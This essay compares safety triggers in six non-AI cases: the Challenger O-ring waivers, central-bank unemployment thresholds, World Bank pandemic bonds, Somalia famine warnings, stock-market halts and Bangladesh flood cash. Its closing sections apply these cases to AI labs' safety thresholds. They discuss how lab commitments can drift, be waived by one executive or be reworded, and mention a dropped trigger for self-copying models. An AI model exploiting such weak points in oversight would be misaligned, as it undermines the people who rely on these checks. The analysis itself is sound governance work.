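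Gas did reach the rings, first in 1981 and more often from 1984. NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded by estimating that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, and NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5 percent.

In June 1985, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. Gas had also damaged the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a "launch constraint" on all later flights. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in force until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

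Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights because he and his colleagues had concluded that technicians had leak-tested the joint at too low a pressure, so the surrounding putty hid a faulty ring. Technicians doubled the pressure, and the commission's table of damage lists no damage to a secondary ring on the next six flights. But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the primary rings. Five of the six flights came back with heat marks or damage at the seals.

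One manager had imposed the constraint, interpreted it and lifted it. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the memo requesting closure, later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but five days before the *Challenger* launch someone entered the problem as closed. The flight went ahead with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

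A strict reading of the constraint would have kept *Challenger* on the ground, but almost by luck, because Mulloy had imposed it over the nozzle joint and *Challenger* failed at another type of joint, between two segments of the booster. NASA's launch criteria set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no limit for the joints themselves. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA wait until the rings reached 53°F, the coldest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. No one had invited a safety representative to the call. The joint that failed was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off.

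The managers had looked for a link between temperature and ring damage only among the flights with damaged rings, where none was visible. The link was clear across all flights, since rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

### Whether anyone broke the rules

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe landing became a reason to lower the standard for the next flight. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last one could not show that the risk was small. Even if every flight had carried the same risk of disaster, about 12 percent, a run of 24 safe returns would still happen 5 percent of the time.

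The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct but changed her mind. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes her finding that a constraint at NASA led to an extra review and did not necessarily stop a flight. A signed waiver showed that staff had followed the procedure. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle.

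Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, they judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Tight budgets and schedules made compromise routine. Doubts that were argued over all day at the lowest level of review reached the top as two pages and a ten-minute discussion.

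In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) objects that calling the Challenger launch decision a "mistake" hides the choices behind it. Managers had chosen the joint design, cut back safety oversight, and let the crew fly without telling them about the O-rings. In Allinson's view, obeying the rules excuses none of this. In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but thinks that the appeal to rule-following "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Meiksins adds that Vaughan had limited access to Thiokol, whose engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest.

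Vaughan's reading is also hard to reconcile with the 1980 letter, which required a reason to believe the problem would not recur. If Vaughan is right, a safety rule can fail while everyone obeys it, whereas on the critics' account the procedure gave managers cover. The trigger has the same weakness on both accounts, because one person could grant a waiver and nobody above him had to compare the sixth waiver with the first. Vaughan's later *System Effects* describes a similar pattern before NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when foam debris had become a normal part of flying.

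### Unemployment thresholds in London and Washington

NASA waived its rule without changing it. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve replaced their rules, and may well have been right to do so.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England held interest rates close to zero and wanted people to expect rates to stay there. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve announced that near-zero rates would be appropriate at least while unemployment was above 6.5 percent and expected inflation stayed in check. The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with an unemployment threshold of 7 percent. Its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) listed three "knockouts", any of which would end the promise early. One was a forecast that inflation would be at least 2.5 percent in 18 to 24 months.

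Unemployment fell to 7 percent in about six months, although the Bank of England had expected it to take about three years. The measure had looked sound, since statisticians outside the Bank produced the figures and Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, called measures of unemployment "reliable and well understood".

Weak productivity growth explains much of the surprise. Suppose, in round numbers, that output grows by 3 percent a year and the labour force by 0.5 percent. If output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, firms need about 1 percent more workers each year, and unemployment takes 21 months to fall from 7.8 to 7 percent. If output per worker does not grow, firms need 3 percent more workers each year, and the same fall takes four months.

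In February 2014, with unemployment about to reach 7 percent, the Bank of England announced new guidance to apply from then on. Its *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) confirmed that the old guidance had lapsed. The Bank judged that the economy could still absorb more workers before rates needed to rise. The Federal Reserve acted slightly earlier in the process. It abandoned its unemployment threshold on 19 March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and promised to weigh a wider range of evidence. Its policymakers said their intentions had not changed (Federal Reserve, 2014).

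Both banks kept their promises to hold rates low until unemployment reached a certain level. Neither had promised to raise rates at that point. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) stated that even a knockout would not necessarily lead to an immediate rise. The Federal Reserve had described its figure as a guidepost and not a trigger, according to Fortune's *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore* (2014).

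Later events support the banks' decision to wait. In June 2014 the Federal Reserve still described unemployment as elevated, and inflation was below its goal. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. The Bank of England waited until November 2017, when the British rate was a little over 4 percent. If either had raised rates in early 2014 because unemployment had reached its threshold, it would probably have kept people out of work to fight an inflation problem that did not exist.

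Carney had argued that the threshold was robust to uncertainty about productivity, because if productivity recovered slowly, unemployment would fall to 7 percent sooner. When this happened, the Bank no longer wanted to rely on the number. In June 2014 the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. But outsiders could judge the change for themselves, because the figures for jobs, output and prices were public.

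### A pandemic bond that did not pay for Ebola

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries hit by an epidemic. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries. The riskier bonds, which covered Ebola, paid 11.1 percentage points above the standard lending rate, according to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*.

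Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018. When confirmed deaths reached 170, Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths* reported that the pandemic bonds would pay out at 250. Deaths eventually exceeded 2,200, but the bonds paid nothing. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Reuters journalist Strohecker that the conditions also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. Only a few people had died across the border in Uganda.

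Nobody waived or reinterpreted the contract's terms. That would have been hard to do, because the money was ready, the payout was automatic, and an independent firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions. The same features meant that nobody could correct a definition that excluded one of the deadliest Ebola outbreaks on record.

The narrow definition can be defended because the World Bank had designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders, and a looser condition would have cost donors more. If a $150 million payout had a 4 percent chance each year, investors would want at least $6 million a year to cover the expected loss. If a looser condition raised the chance to 12 percent, they would want at least $18 million.

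The same programme also had a cash fund that allowed more discretion, and in this case it helped more people than the fixed rule did. According to ReliefWeb, the fund approved up to $20 million for Congo within three days of a request. It eventually gave $61.4 million to fight two Ebola outbreaks there, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

The bonds did pay out for COVID-19. Among other conditions, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be still growing. AIR Worldwide reported that the virus qualified on 17 April 2020, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and 64 countries received $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. The money came earlier in these countries' outbreaks than the dates suggest, since the poorest countries then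 had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases. Still, the last transfers took until September, and the World Bank did not renew the insurance.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

The bonds were funded, but their trigger was too narrow. In Somalia in 2010 and 2011, no funding was tied to analysts' warnings, even though the warnings were good.

Two groups of analysts, one funded by the United States and one run by the UN, monitored rainfall, food prices and child malnutrition in Somalia. In August 2010 they warned that a coming La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, would probably bring drought. The rains failed at the end of the year. In March 2011 the American-funded group warned that famine was possible if the next rains failed too, and they were also poor. Aid increased sharply only after the UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July.

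A later study commissioned by the two groups estimated that about 258,000 people died because of the crisis between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them children under five. UN officials have since said that about half of the deaths came before the declaration.

Donors had in effect used a threshold as their trigger. At the death rate required for a famine declaration, a population of one million loses 200 people a day. If relief takes 90 days to arrive, 18,000 people die before it does, even if the death rate rises no further.

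Inattention was only part of the reason for the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had barred many aid agencies. American law exposed aid workers to prosecution if supplies reached the group. Each warning was also uncertain when issued, and a donor who waited another month could hope for rain. But no agreement set the level of malnutrition or failed rainfall that would release a given amount of money, so waiting was always the default.

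When drought returned in 2017, donors paid earlier and Somalia avoided a famine declaration. They still had no binding trigger, but they remembered 2011, and aid workers could reach more of the country. Donors can therefore respond without being forced to, but this depends on who remembers the previous crisis.

### Stock-market halts in March 2020

American stock exchanges halt trading under a rule so specific that very little depends on memory. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

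The S&P 500 closed at 2,972 on Friday 6 March 2020, so the first trigger for halting trading on Monday was 2,764. Fear of the coronavirus and a collapse in the oil price sent the index down to that level within five minutes of the opening, and trading stopped. The first trigger also halted trading on 12, 16 and 18 March. None of these halts required an official's decision, and nobody could ask for a waiver.

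A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. But these are the people who run the system, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the halts. The index still fell 12 percent on 16 March. The only certain finding is that the agreed response followed the trigger all four times.

Regulators had repeatedly changed this rule for sensible reasons, but they did so between crises, when no exchange was about to cross the trigger. The first version, adopted after the crash of 1987, applied when the Dow Jones index fell by a set number of points. As share prices rose, that number became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 the rule shut the market after a drop of only about 7 percent, and regulators switched to much larger percentages. Those were too high to stop the "flash crash" of May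 2010, so regulators lowered them.

An automatic rule with a published threshold can still be a bad rule. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide trading halts, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent move and closure for the day after a 7 percent move. The thresholds were so close together that once trading had paused at the first, traders had reason to sell before the market reached the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

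### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

The Jamuna river floods in most years, and aid usually arrives after the flooding. In 2020 the UN tried paying before the flood. Its emergency fund had agreed in advance who would get money, how much, and which forecast would trigger the payment.

The plan's first step began on 4 July, when a ten-day forecast showed a high chance of severe flooding and aid agencies started to prepare. The second began on 11 July, when the national flood centre's five-day forecast confirmed the danger and the fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of roughly 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. Other agencies supplied animal feed, storage drums and hygiene kits.

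*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) compared families who had received the cash with similar families whom the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less on costly terms.

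This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. It also compared cash with no cash, so it shows that the money helped but is weaker evidence that paying early is better than paying the same amount a few weeks later.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Public measure | Independent reading | Automatic action | Money set aside | Cost to whoever must act | Reversible |
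|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* constraint | No | No | On paper, but one manager could waive it | No | High: grounded flights and a redesign | Yes |
| Unemployment thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | High if rates rise too soon | Partly |
| Pandemic bonds, Ebola | Yes, but complicated | Yes | Yes | Yes | High for investors, who had no say | No |
| Somalia warnings | Yes | Mostly | No | No | High: money, legal risk and danger to staff | No |
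| Stock-market halts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Low: 15 minutes of trading | Yes |
| Bangladesh flood cash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low, as donors had already paid | No, but useful even without a flood |

In the two cases that held, the measure is public, the party that must act does not control the reading, the response is automatic, and acting requires little sacrifice. The pandemic bonds had the first three features and funding as well, but their conditions did not capture the harm. Somalia had a public measure and an independent reading, but no response was attached to them. China's halts had most of the four features and still did not hold. These six cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how much each feature contributes.

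Low cost probably matters so much because it makes false alarms tolerable. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and F the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

p > F ÷ (B + F)

If acting on a real danger does 10 units of good and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, it makes sense to act when the chance of danger exceeds about 9 percent. If a false alarm does 40 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. In Bangladesh, a false alarm did little harm because cash is useful to a poor family even in a dry year. At NASA, a false alarm could have grounded the shuttle for months, and managers demanded correspondingly strong evidence of danger. On the separate question of ice on *Challenger*'s launch pad, the Presidential Commission found that NASA appeared to want a contractor to prove that the launch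 was unsafe.

### Features that lab commitments share

AI labs' commitments mostly lack a public measure and an independent party to read it. No outside evaluator can declare that a threshold has been crossed the way AIR Worldwide could for the pandemic bonds.

OpenAI's default action is to hold a model back, but its chief executive can lift the hold, much as Mulloy could at NASA. Anthropic's November 2026 finding on automated research was closer to a famine warning, because people learned something important from it but had to decide for themselves how to respond.

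The labs come closest to the Bangladesh scheme when they prepare beforehand, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Those safeguards were also fairly cheap. A halt in training is expensive and only partly reversible, because the lab can restart the work but may not recover its lead. A lab can withdraw a released model while customers use it on the lab's own computers, but not once somebody else has the weights.

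All four ways of failing have some counterpart at the labs. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons partly because the company had already judged a similar model to be below it. One such comparison is reasonable, but over a long chain of them the standard could drift, as NASA's erosion limits did. The labs' fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021, guard against this if testers keep comparing new models with them.

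Anthropic also reworded its research threshold as its models approached it, much as the central banks replaced their numbers. It argued that offsetting a slowdown is different from runaway progress, and that argument may be as sound as theirs. But British productivity figures were public in 2014, while hardly anyone outside Anthropic can see how fast its research would have gone without AI. The company's late decision to exclude more insiders from its security standard raises the same question as the Ebola bonds, which is whether a narrower definition still covers the harm people care about.

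### Where the comparison breaks down

Floods and market falls happen often enough for people to improve the triggers they use to respond to them. Forecasters on the Jamuna can compare a prediction with the water level almost every summer, and regulators had three decades of market falls to learn from before March 2020. A lab, by contrast, reaches a given threshold once or twice. Nobody yet knows how many of its alarms were false, because if a model never helped with a weapon, it may have been harmless, its safeguards may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried.

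A trigger for AI also becomes outdated faster than one for floods, because a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to list, while the Jamuna will be much the same river next year. Anthropic had to drop one of its first triggers, for models that can copy themselves, after only a year. A lab that never changed its thresholds would soon be monitoring the wrong things, so a change in wording is weaker evidence of bad faith at a lab than at a flood agency. But the need for updates also makes it easier for a lab to excuse weakening a trigger.

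Rivals make the largest difference to whether a fixed trigger holds. The UN has no rival to worry about when it pays families beside a rising river, because the payments don't make the water rise faster. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, every American stock exchange has to stop trading at the same moment, so none of them loses business to another by obeying. If one exchange had stopped alone in March 2020, its customers would have traded elsewhere, and its owners might soon have asked for a waiver. A lab that halts training has no assurance that its rivals will halt too.
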